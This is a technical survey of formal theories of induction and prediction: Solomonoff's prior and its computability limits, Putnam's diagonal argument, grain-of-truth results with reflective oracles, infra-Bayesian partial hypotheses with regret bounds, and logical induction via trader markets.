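If the true sequence is the output of a 100-bit program, M gives every opening of that sequence, however long, a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This probability is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to each bit that occurred. The product falls by at least half each time the agent gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so the agent can do that at most 100 times in the whole infinite sequence.

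A similar bound holds when the truth is a computable distribution μ and the data are random. In terms of the logarithmic score, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives it as

expected score of M − expected score of μ ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of observations, so the total error is finite and the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) credits this result to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff.

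A bound on total errors doesn't show when they will occur. If a sequence repeats one patternless block of a million bits forever, the bound allows about a million errors, but an agent that has seen the block once needs only to notice the repetition to predict the rest. For such cases, the 2007 paper gives a second bound, on future errors, which depends on how complex the truth is *given* the data so far.

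M also depends on the choice of universal computer. Any universal computer can imitate any other, so switching computers changes the length of each program by at most a constant. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence, two versions of M can differ by any factor. He also doubts the popular idea that Solomonoff's theory justifies a preference for simple hypotheses. The agent converges because every computable hypothesis has positive weight, and it would also converge if those weights had nothing to do with simplicity.

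### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's simplified version, the argument starts from any computable predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run the predictor with no data, and find a bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. If there is a tie, choose 1.
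2. Make this the first bit of the sequence.
3. Run the predictor on the sequence so far, and again choose a bit that it gives a probability of 1/2 or less.
4. Add this bit to the sequence, and go back to step 3.

The sequence is computable, because a program can carry out every step. Yet the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. Its score rises by at least ln 2 with every bit, while a predictor that contains the program for the sequence has a score of zero.

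The sequence can be simple. Laplace's rule, applied to bits, first gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 0, which returns the forecast to 1/2. The sequence that defeats the rule is therefore 1, 0, 1, 0, repeating forever. An agent can add alternation to its hypotheses, but that makes it a new computable predictor, and the same steps produce a sequence that defeats it.

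Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. The obstacle to computing it is that some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no program can identify all of them in advance.

Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970, included the programs that get stuck, whose probabilities for the next bit may add up to less than 1. A computer can list all the hypotheses in this larger class, and the mixture over the class also belongs to it. A computer can also approximate the probability that the mixture gives to any opening sequence of bits, using estimates that rise toward the true value. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and rising estimates of both don't guarantee a rising estimate of the ratio, so the mixture may still not avoid Putnam's argument.

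Sterkenburg proves this with another diagonal argument, from a 2019 article of his. If a computer could approximate the forecasts from below, we could feed the predictor 1s until an estimate showed that it gave a probability above 1/2 to another 1. This must happen eventually, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable. We would then insert a 0 and start again. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many 0s, and the predictor gave each of them a probability below 1/2. This contradicts its convergence on computable sequences.

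The forecasts are only *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. Anyone using the forecasts has to stop the program at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction.

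Defenders of Solomonoff's theory often treat it as an ideal to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that this gives almost no guidance, since any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for a suitable choice of computer. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that an approximation can be extremely good on average and still fail badly in a particular world. Suppose an approximation matches Solomonoff's forecasts except after one opening sequence, to which M gives a probability of one in a billion, and that it then forecasts 50:50 for the next million bits. Averaged over M, this lowers the total score by at most about 0.001. But in a world that is certain to begin with that opening, the agent makes a million useless forecasts. The paper proves that the worst-case error can grow exponentially with the complexity of the true environment.

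Putnam also wanted an inductive logic to cover a language rich enough for all of science. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show how far from computable this can make the probabilities. In a framework from 1982 that they examine, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. A definition of such probabilities in the language of arithmetic would also give a definition of arithmetical truth, as whatever has probability 1, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such definition exists. So the probabilities aren't even limit-computable. When Mercier and colleagues base the probabilities on what is provable instead of what is true, some of them become definable in arithmetic, but they are still not computable.

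An agent that runs on a computer therefore always leaves out some computable hypothesis. Even with Solomonoff's prior, it still needs a catch-all or some way to expand its list of hypotheses.

### Being certain of one's own success

Gordon Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) raises an objection that also applies to ideal agents. A Bayesian who asks a yes-or-no question about an infinite sequence must be certain that her probability will converge to the right answer, even though there are a great many sequences on which it won't.

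Suppose an agent wants to know whether an infinite sequence of bits is all 0s from some point on. She gives half her prior to the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin tosses, and divides the other half among all the sequences that end in endless 0s, giving each a positive probability. A long enough run of 0s raises her probability for "yes" above 99%, and a long enough stretch of typical coin tosses then lowers it below 1%. If the two keep alternating, the sequence contains infinitely many 1s, so the answer is "no", but she becomes nearly certain of "yes" infinitely often. She gives the set of all such sequences a probability of zero. By a standard from topology, however, these sequences are *typical*, so she succeeds only on exceptional ones.

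Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that this standard is a poor guide to what anyone should expect. By the same standard, the proportion of heads in a typical sequence of coin tosses keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 1. An agent whose probabilities respected the standard would have to take that behaviour seriously for every coin. This seems right, and it makes the word "typical" much less worrying, but the agent is still certain that she will succeed. Adam Elga traced that certainty to countable additivity, an assumption that lets an agent add up infinitely many probabilities. Agents who reject it can have some doubt about their success.

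The Bayesian guarantee about scores is on firmer ground, because it holds for every sequence, including one chosen to confuse her.

### Worlds that contain similar agents

Solomonoff's agent has the truth among its hypotheses if the world is computable. But the agent isn't computable, so a world with two such agents isn't either, and each would lack the correct hypothesis about the other. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. The task is to find a large class of strategies that includes an agent's best response when the agent is uncertain which strategies in the class the others use.

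Small classes with this property are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. One such class contains the strategies "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", for every t including infinity. Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, one of them is a best response. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* points out that if we add "cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move", the best response may no longer be in the class.

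A player can't solve the problem by simulating the other, because the other may be simulating the first, and neither simulation would ever finish. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) replaces simulation with an imaginary device. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Does machine T output 1 with a probability greater than p?", and T may itself consult the oracle. It follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
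- If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

If T might run forever without any output, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either output.

The third rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

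An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, a and b, whose expected values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1. It constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (V(a) − V(b) + 1)

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. It then takes action a if the answer is yes and b if it is no. When the two actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and so may the agent.

The class of strategies that machines can compute with the oracle has the required property. It contains every computable strategy, a mixture that gives weight to every strategy in the class, and best responses to that mixture.

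The 2016 paper also showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The proof lists all possible questions and searches for answers to them. At stage k, the search considers answers to the first k questions, with each answer's probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the machines for k steps to check for contradictions, refines the answers if there are none, and backtracks if there are. There are finitely many options at each stage, so backtracking eventually stops changing any given answer and the answer converges, but the search gives no signal that it has finished backtracking.

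Having a grain of truth doesn't guarantee that agents behave well together. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose a side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the players don't know what game they are in. The first repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever and the second always plays heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. Either could easily do better, but if each player's prior makes it very likely that any deviation leads to zero reward forever, neither will ever try. Agents that use *Thompson sampling* avoid this problem. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Over time, the probability that each agent's strategy is within any chosen margin ε of a best response goes to 1.

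*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends and corrects this work. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The earlier paper claimed that ordinary Bayesian players, without Thompson sampling, would converge in a known repeated game, but it didn't properly state or prove the result. The new paper proves that if every player knows the game and has a suitable prior over the oracle-computable strategies, their play comes to resemble an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no one can gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the 2016 version supposed that they did. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

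Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. One assumes that for every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one whose moves the random strategy always makes with at least some fixed probability. The new class breaks this condition because it contains a strategy built by a diagonal construction like Putnam's. In round t, the player asks the oracle what the t-th machine on a list of all machines is likely to do, and does something else. This strategy therefore differs from every deterministic machine at least once.

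However, all the players must share the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. They think it is more reasonable for an agent that predicts its own behaviour, and perhaps for people who share a culture. The strategies are also only limit-computable, so a real player would again have to use an estimate of unknown quality.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

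Each hypothesis so far has assigned a probability to everything the agent might observe. But no single distribution expresses the claim "every even-numbered bit is 0, and the rest may be anything", because a distribution must also give probabilities for the odd-numbered bits.

An ordinary Bayesian could fill the gap by treating the odd-numbered bits as tosses of a fair coin. Suppose her only other hypothesis is that every bit has a 90% chance of being 0. In the first 200 bits, all 100 even-numbered bits are 0, and so are 90 of the odd-numbered ones. The odds in favour of the second hypothesis are then about 260 billion to one, so she gives the next even-numbered bit a 10% chance of being 1. Her first hypothesis predicted every even-numbered bit correctly, but it became improbable because of an arbitrary guess about the odd-numbered ones.

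Solomonoff's mixture contains enough hypotheses to avoid this particular mistake. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that a version of the mixture learns computable patterns in some bits of a sequence even if the rest follow no computable rule. But this version isn't computable either.

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, lets a hypothesis be a set of distributions. For example, a hypothesis can be the set of all distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. Each set must be *convex*, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is anywhere in its set, so several hypotheses can be true at once. Unlike the probabilities of ordinary hypotheses, theirs don't have to sum to 1.

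When the observations are finite in number, the agent updates a set by conditioning every distribution that gave the data a positive probability, discarding the rest, and adding any limits of the resulting distributions. If the first bit is 1, the hypothesis about even-numbered bits still restricts future bits in the same way. If the second bit is 1, no distributions remain, because every distribution in the set gave that outcome a probability of zero.

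The agent still needs one forecast, and Kosoy obtains it from an imaginary betting market, similar to the one logical induction uses for mathematical sentences. Each hypothesis has gamblers who bet whenever the market's forecast lies outside the hypothesis's set of distributions. If the market charges 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 when the next even-numbered bit is 0, a gambler buys it and makes 10 cents if the hypothesis is true. When the forecast is outside a convex set, there is always a bet with zero expected profit under the forecast and positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. The market sets its prices so that, whatever happens, the gamblers as a group can't make a net profit, which limits what each gambler can win. If the gambler in the example can win at most $5 and the hypothesis is true, the market can charge 90 cents or less for such a ticket at most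 50 times.

Kosoy proves that for any countable list of partial hypotheses, some forecaster converges to every true hypothesis on the list. With probability 1, the distance between its forecast and each true hypothesis's updated set shrinks to zero. This holds even if an opponent who can see the forecasts chooses the odd-numbered bits.

If the task is only to predict the next bit, the even-numbered case resembles the specialists that abstain outside their own subject. Partial hypotheses can be more flexible than that. For example, if each observation is 0, 1 or 2, a partial hypothesis could be that each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. This would fit any process observed through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

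The convergence is weaker than the merging an ordinary Bayesian gets from a grain of truth. Kosoy's distance measure gives less weight to differences in the far future, and whoever sets up the forecaster has to choose how far ahead it should be reliable. The proof also shows only that suitable market prices exist, not how long a computer would take to find them.

### Acting on the worst case

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, extends this idea from forecasts to decisions. Appel writes as Diffractor, and Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, present it as a solution to the problem of misspecified priors. The agent values each action by its worst case:

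value of action a = the lowest expected reward of a under any distribution in the set

If the agent's only hypothesis is the one about even-numbered bits, it will pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next even-numbered bit is 0, since the worst case is a gain of 5 cents. It won't pay 10 cents for the same ticket on an odd-numbered bit, although 90% of those bits have been 0.

Ranking bets by their worst-case expected value can conflict with simple updating. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. One ticket pays $1 if a ball drawn at random is red or green, and another pays $1 if it is blue or green. Their worst-case expected values are 1/3 and 2/3 of a dollar, so an agent using this rule takes the second. It then learns that the ball isn't green. If it conditions each distribution separately, red has probability at least 1/3,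 but blue may have probability 0. The agent would now pay to swap its ticket for the first one, undoing a plan it had good reason to make.

The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by having the agent remember, for each distribution, how probable the observation was and what reward it expected in the cases that the observation has ruled out. Here both tickets would have paid $1 for a green ball. When the agent counts that payoff, the tickets' values remain 1/3 and 2/3, and it keeps its ticket. adamShimi, who wrote a guide to the theory, describes this feature as ensuring that updates don't discard useful information. The theory's mathematical objects, called *infradistributions*, generalise sets of probability distributions, as nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* explains.

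How much does an agent lose while it is still learning which partial hypotheses are true? Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, answer this for an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis gives a convex set of distributions for each action. The environment can pick any distribution from the true hypothesis's set in each round, and may react to what the agent has done before. Over T rounds, they define

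regret = T × (highest worst-case value of any action) − (expected total reward)

Regret is measured against this worst-case value because an earlier result shows that regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. If the agent has low regret for every hypothesis on its list, its average reward will eventually be at least about as high as the highest average reward that any true hypothesis on the list guarantees.

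Their method again uses a market. Every hypothesis has a bettor, and updating consists of changes in the bettors' wealth. An additional bettor, the pessimist, profits if the market's reward forecast is too high. Suppose that a slot machine pays 0.8 on average and the true hypothesis is that it pays at least 0.7. A market forecast of 0.9 is consistent with that hypothesis, so its bettor has no reason to bet against the forecast, but the pessimist makes money until the forecast comes down. In each round, the agent randomises between actions so that it either does well under the hypotheses that resemble the market's forecast or learns something that helps distinguish them.

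With a finite list, the error in learning a true hypothesis grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, much as it does for an ordinary Bayesian. Appel and Kosoy apply the method to two standard problems. In the first, each hypothesis is a point in a space of Z dimensions that imposes linear constraints on the probabilities. An earlier bound on the regret grew with Z², and theirs grows with Z. The second involves T episodes of H steps each, with S possible states and A possible actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

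H × √(S³ × A × T)

The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3), so the new one is lower in the long run. But the new bound rises much faster with the number of states. With ten states and five actions, and rewards on the same scale, it becomes lower only after about 50 million episodes. Both are upper limits, so either method may do better in practice.

Partial hypotheses make it much easier for the agent's list to include a true one. The agent could include "anything may happen", the set of all distributions. Like a catch-all, this covers whatever the agent hasn't thought of, but it needs no likelihood and takes no probability away from other true hypotheses. However, it guarantees nothing better than the worst possible reward, so an agent with no other true hypothesis has no useful guarantee. The agent is also cautious when a hypothesis leaves out something important. The agent that wouldn't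 bet on odd-numbered bits could bet on them if it also had the hypothesis that each one has at least an 80% chance of being 0, but someone has to add that hypothesis.

The other drawback is computing time. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for the problem with states and episodes isn't computationally efficient. They leave open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows only with √T, and polynomially with H, S and A.

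## Logical induction

An agent that uses partial hypotheses does not need a complete model of the world, but it still has to know what each hypothesis implies. Ordinary Bayesian theory also requires this. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, arithmetic proves it, so it follows from any statement of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so an agent that obeys these laws must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

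In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a way to handle this *logical uncertainty*, which an agent can reduce just by thinking. They write that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, they were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, but they couldn't use probability theory to work out by how much.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a bookie can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that this standard is too demanding, because the bookie only needs to know one theorem that the agent doesn't. If the agent pays 10 cents for a $1 bet that a digit it hasn't calculated is a 7, a bookie who has calculated the digit and found a 3 is certain to win. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookies but limit their computing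 time.

### Sentences as shares

Each day the agent sets prices for sentences in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the agent's probability. A *deductive process* outputs theorems. In the paper's standard example, by day n it has output every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

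A *trader* is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is *efficiently computable* if it outputs its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

Garrabrant and colleagues use *plausible worlds* to value the trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published by day n true. Some false arithmetic sentences may be true in it if the deductive process hasn't yet ruled them out. The trader's net worth in a world is its cash, which may be negative, plus the value its shares would have there.

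Now collect the trader's net worth on every day, in every world that is plausible on that day:

{ net worth on day n in world W : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }

The trader *exploits* the prices if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion.

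For example, suppose a program can quickly write down a list of sentences, and the deductive process proves the nth one on day 10n. On day n, the agent prices the nth sentence at 0.40. A trader who buys one share every day has spent $400 by day 1,000. The process has proved only the first 100 sentences, and in some plausible world the other 900 are all false, so the trader's net worth there is −$300. That worst-case value keeps falling by an average of 30 cents a day. The trader therefore doesn't exploit the prices, even though every share will eventually pay.

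A more patient trader buys a share of the first sentence on day 1 and waits for its proof on day 10. It then buys a share of the tenth sentence, waits until day 100, and so on. It never risks more than 40 cents and makes 60 cents on each share. By day 1,000 it has made $1.80, and its profits grow without limit, so it exploits the prices. A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing these sentences at 0.40.

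A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, and the process then proves "φ or ψ". In every plausible world, at least one of the two is true, so shares that cost $5 are worth at least $10.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process, by giving an algorithm:

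1. **List the traders.** The algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs the program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that scales down its trades so that it can't lose more than $b in any plausible world.
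3. **Combine them into a firm.** The kth trader joins on day k. Its copy with a loss limit of $b receives a weight of 2^(−k−b), and the firm's trade is the weighted sum of all the copies' trades.
4. **Set prices at which the firm can make almost no money.**

The firm can lose at most $2 on all the copies together. If some trader exploits the prices, so does one of its copies, and the firm's net worth is at least that copy's net worth times its weight, minus $2. The firm would then exploit the prices too, so the algorithm only has to set prices that the firm cannot exploit.

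It does this by finding a fixed point of a procedure that takes a list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Because the firm's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list of prices stays the same under this procedure. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1 or sells it for nothing, so it can't make a profit. For instance, suppose one part of the firm buys 2 × (0.9 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, and another buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.70, the first buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4.

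The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices so close to the fixed point that the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The firm therefore gains at most $1 in total.

Continuity is essential because sentences can refer to their own prices. Consider "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance their orders. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) solves a related problem in a similar way. Its predictor consults an oracle whose answers depend on what the predictor would compute, and the proof uses a fixed point to find a predictor and oracle that are consistent with each other.

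### Why no trader has to be right

Convergence theorems for Bayesian agents require the truth, or something close to it, to be among the agent's hypotheses, but logical induction doesn't require this of its traders. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main lessons of their work. If φ and "not φ" together cost 80 cents, a trader can buy both and make 20 cents, whatever φ means. Another trader may rely only on the fact that a certain program never outputs an odd number. Traders can take the combined forecast as input and correct a small part of it, whereas the specialist algorithms studied in computer science abstain or make their own forecast.

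New traders join every day with ever smaller weights, but a small weight can only delay a trader's influence, not prevent it. The 40th trader's copies, for example, have a combined weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If that trader exploited the prices, it would make unlimited profits, and any positive fraction of an unlimited profit is also unlimited. The shrinking weights therefore do not revive Earman's worry about late theories.

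A new trader earns nothing for explaining theorems published before it joined, although its program may analyze those theorems before it trades. Similarly, a new hypothesis gets no credit for explaining earlier data under Sterkenburg and de Heide's forward-looking rule. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence only in a weak sense. They get better at finding patterns in old data, but they "invent" theories by brute force, running through every efficient program.

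The list of traders is therefore fixed from the start, and the algorithm only determines when each one joins. Adding a trader is not expansion in the sense of acquiring an idea new to the system. But the agent doesn't need a catch-all, or a likelihood for one, because if its current traders all miss a pattern that an efficient program could profit from, such a program will eventually join.

### What the criterion guarantees

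For most of the theorems, the proof describes a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false.

The price of each sentence converges. If a price fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. By contrast, the Bayesian with two false hypotheses about a coin can swing between them forever.

The limiting prices are also *coherent*. They are 1 for theorems and 0 for sentences that the axioms refute, and they form a probability distribution over all consistent ways of completing the axioms. Earlier algorithms could do this too, and even a trivial one can get the theorems right by pricing every sentence at 0 until it is proved. Unlike these algorithms, a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs are found.

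Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. For each input n, running the program would prove the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", but the run may take longer than the age of the universe. Because these sentences are all provable and can be written down quickly, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The agent may not know which output will occur, but its prices for "0", "1" and "2" on input n eventually add up to about 1.

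If the agent can't find a pattern, it learns the overall frequency. Suppose the nth sentence is the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the positions grow so fast that no trader can calculate the digits in time. If there is also no efficient way to pick out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest, the prices approach 0.10. The agent's prices can be right even when its record looks poorly calibrated. Suppose that sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and that a remote digit of π determines whether the sentences in a block are all true or all false. The right price for each sentence is 0.50, yet after a block of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of all the sentences so far have been true.

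A sentence that the axioms don't refute has a limiting price above zero. Otherwise a trader could exploit the market by buying one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total, while the number of shares it held would grow without limit. Because the sentence is never refuted, there is always a plausible world in which every share pays out. The definition of exploitation counts these possible gains even if the shares never actually pay out.

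This is a version of Cromwell's rule for mathematics, but it applies only in the limit. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion. A stronger theorem covers theories with infinitely many axioms. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with what the agent already accepts, there is a positive limiting probability that all of them are true together. Solomonoff's prior doesn't have this property. It gives the first n axioms of arithmetic a joint probability that shrinks to zero as n grows, which is why an agent that conditions it on one axiom after another may behave badly. When the sentences describe a sequence of bits about which the axioms say nothing, the limiting prices also satisfy

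P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x)

for every opening x, where M is Solomonoff's prior and C is a positive constant. Like Solomonoff's forecasts, these limiting prices are only limit-computable.

Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that an agent should become certain of a general claim as it checks more and more of the claim's instances. Logical inductors violate this condition. For example, a logical inductor learns to believe that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction of up to n symbols, or up to any length that a program can calculate from n. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays strictly between 0 and 1. The axioms can't rule out worlds with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones, and in some of these worlds an extra number represents a proof of a contradiction. No computable method can both satisfy Gaifman's condition and be coherent in the limit. Mercier and colleagues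 trace the condition to the assumption that the ordinary numbers are the only objects in every possible world.

### Predicting its own prices

A logical inductor can also form beliefs about its own probabilities. Let the nth sentence be "this sentence's price on day n is below 0.80". If the agent were confident that the sentence was true, its price would be high and the sentence would be false. The prices approach 0.80 so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they will end up just above or just below it.

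With 0.50 in place of 0.80, these sentences closely resemble the sequence Putnam used to defeat computable predictors. The agent never learns to predict them, but no efficient trader can make unlimited money from its failure.

The agent also learns to trust its later judgement. Its current price for a sentence approaches the price it expects to set on a given later day. And if p is a probability such as 0.95, then roughly

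P(φ is true, given that my later probability for φ exceeds p) ≥ p

It can hold this view while still thinking that φ is improbable. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, because the agent shouldn't completely trust its later self about self-referring sentences. If φ is the sentence "the agent's later probability for φ will be below 0.50", then φ is false if that probability is 0.50 or more.

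### Changing one's mind without evidence

A logical inductor's prices may change because the deductive process has published a theorem, because a new trader has joined, or because an existing trader has had time for a longer calculation. The last two events needn't correspond to any proposition that the agent could condition on. Abram Demski draws a general lesson from this in his 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism*. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose view Demski described in a talk that year as "more or less the same insight" as the one behind logical induction.

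Radical probabilists still want an agent's beliefs to obey the laws of probability at any time, though a logical inductor's beliefs do so only approximately. But they reject the assumption that an observation makes some proposition certain, which the essay calls "dogmatism of perception". They also reject "empiricism", the assumption that beliefs should change only in response to observations.

Jeffrey conditioning already allows for uncertain observations. Suppose a filmgoer hears muffled voices through the cinema door, and her probability that the film is in German rises from 50% to 90%. Bayesians may wonder where the 90% came from. Demski prefers to describe such cases as *virtual evidence*, where the filmgoer judges only how strongly the sound favours German. Here it does so by nine to one, so the same evidence would move someone who began at 20% to about 69%.

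Rejecting empiricism matters more for awareness growth. It allows the filmgoer to raise her probability for "thriller" from 0.50 to 0.62 just because she noticed that the language might be easy. The agent's trust in its later judgement limits such changes, since its present probability must be close to the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Like Pettigrew's requirement, this doesn't exclude any particular change. Logical induction also places some limits on these changes over the long run. If probabilities for thrillers regularly rose after people thought about the language, a trader could buy early and profit until the early prices rose. But the criterion permits any mistake the agent makes only finitely often, so it can't settle what the filmgoer should believe about one film.

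The theory also does not explain each change in a way that an agent could use as a rule. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and hope that someone will find clearer principles.

### From probabilities to decisions

A logical inductor doesn't choose actions, and using its probabilities to choose them is difficult. An agent has to consider what would happen if it took each available action, but once it has proved which one it will take, the others are logically impossible. For example, in 1993 a mathematician could have given a sensible answer about what would follow for elliptic curves if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, any statement follows logically from the assumption that it is false. Garrabrant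 and colleagues think a logical inductor may give reasonable answers to such questions before a proof is found, but they haven't proved this.

A related problem arises for programs that can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses programs such as FairBot, which cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. FairBot's decision depends only on whether it finds a proof within its limits, so it cannot act on a statement that is merely probable. The survey presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to such statements.

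*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts instead from decisions, with hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. Roughly, an agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommended actions yield the high rewards promised.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 60 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of π is even. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 90 cents, but the tickets pay only about 50 cents on average. Another recommends the cash and promises 60 cents, which the agent always receives when it follows that advice. The agent learns to take the cash except in occasional tests, which it can space so far apart that their average cost per choice shrinks to zero. It needs only advice that turns out well, not a true hypothesis about the digits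 of π. It learns from the actions it actually took, so it doesn't have to judge what would have happened had it acted differently.

Oesterheld and colleagues designed the theory partly for games, in which other players predict the agent and the usual assumption of unlimited logical knowledge leads to contradictions. They prove a *folk theorem* about the strategies that such agents can settle on. Such theorems typically show that many outcomes are stable, including cooperative ones, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. The theory therefore allows these agents to learn to cooperate but does not show that they will.

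### How long it takes, and in what language

Nearly all these guarantees concern what happens eventually, and no program can calculate how long that takes. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price always stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. Someone could then search for a proof of the sentence while also watching for a price that is too low after that day. If the sentence is provable, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so for a small enough margin a low price eventually appears. Together, the two searches would determine whether any given sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no program can do.

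The algorithm limits how much each trader can win. The firm gains at most $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so a copy with weight w can win at most 3/w dollars. If the patient trader from the earlier example is 40th on the list, its copy with a loss limit of $2 can win about $13 trillion. If it starts with $1 and reinvests everything, each proof multiplies its money by 2.5. It would pass the limit with its 33rd purchase, so the agent can't keep the price at 0.40 for that long. But each purchase takes ten times as long as the last, and the 33rd would pay off only after day 10³⁴. Cleverer traders could force a correction sooner, but the theory doesn't guarantee that any of them is near the top of the list.

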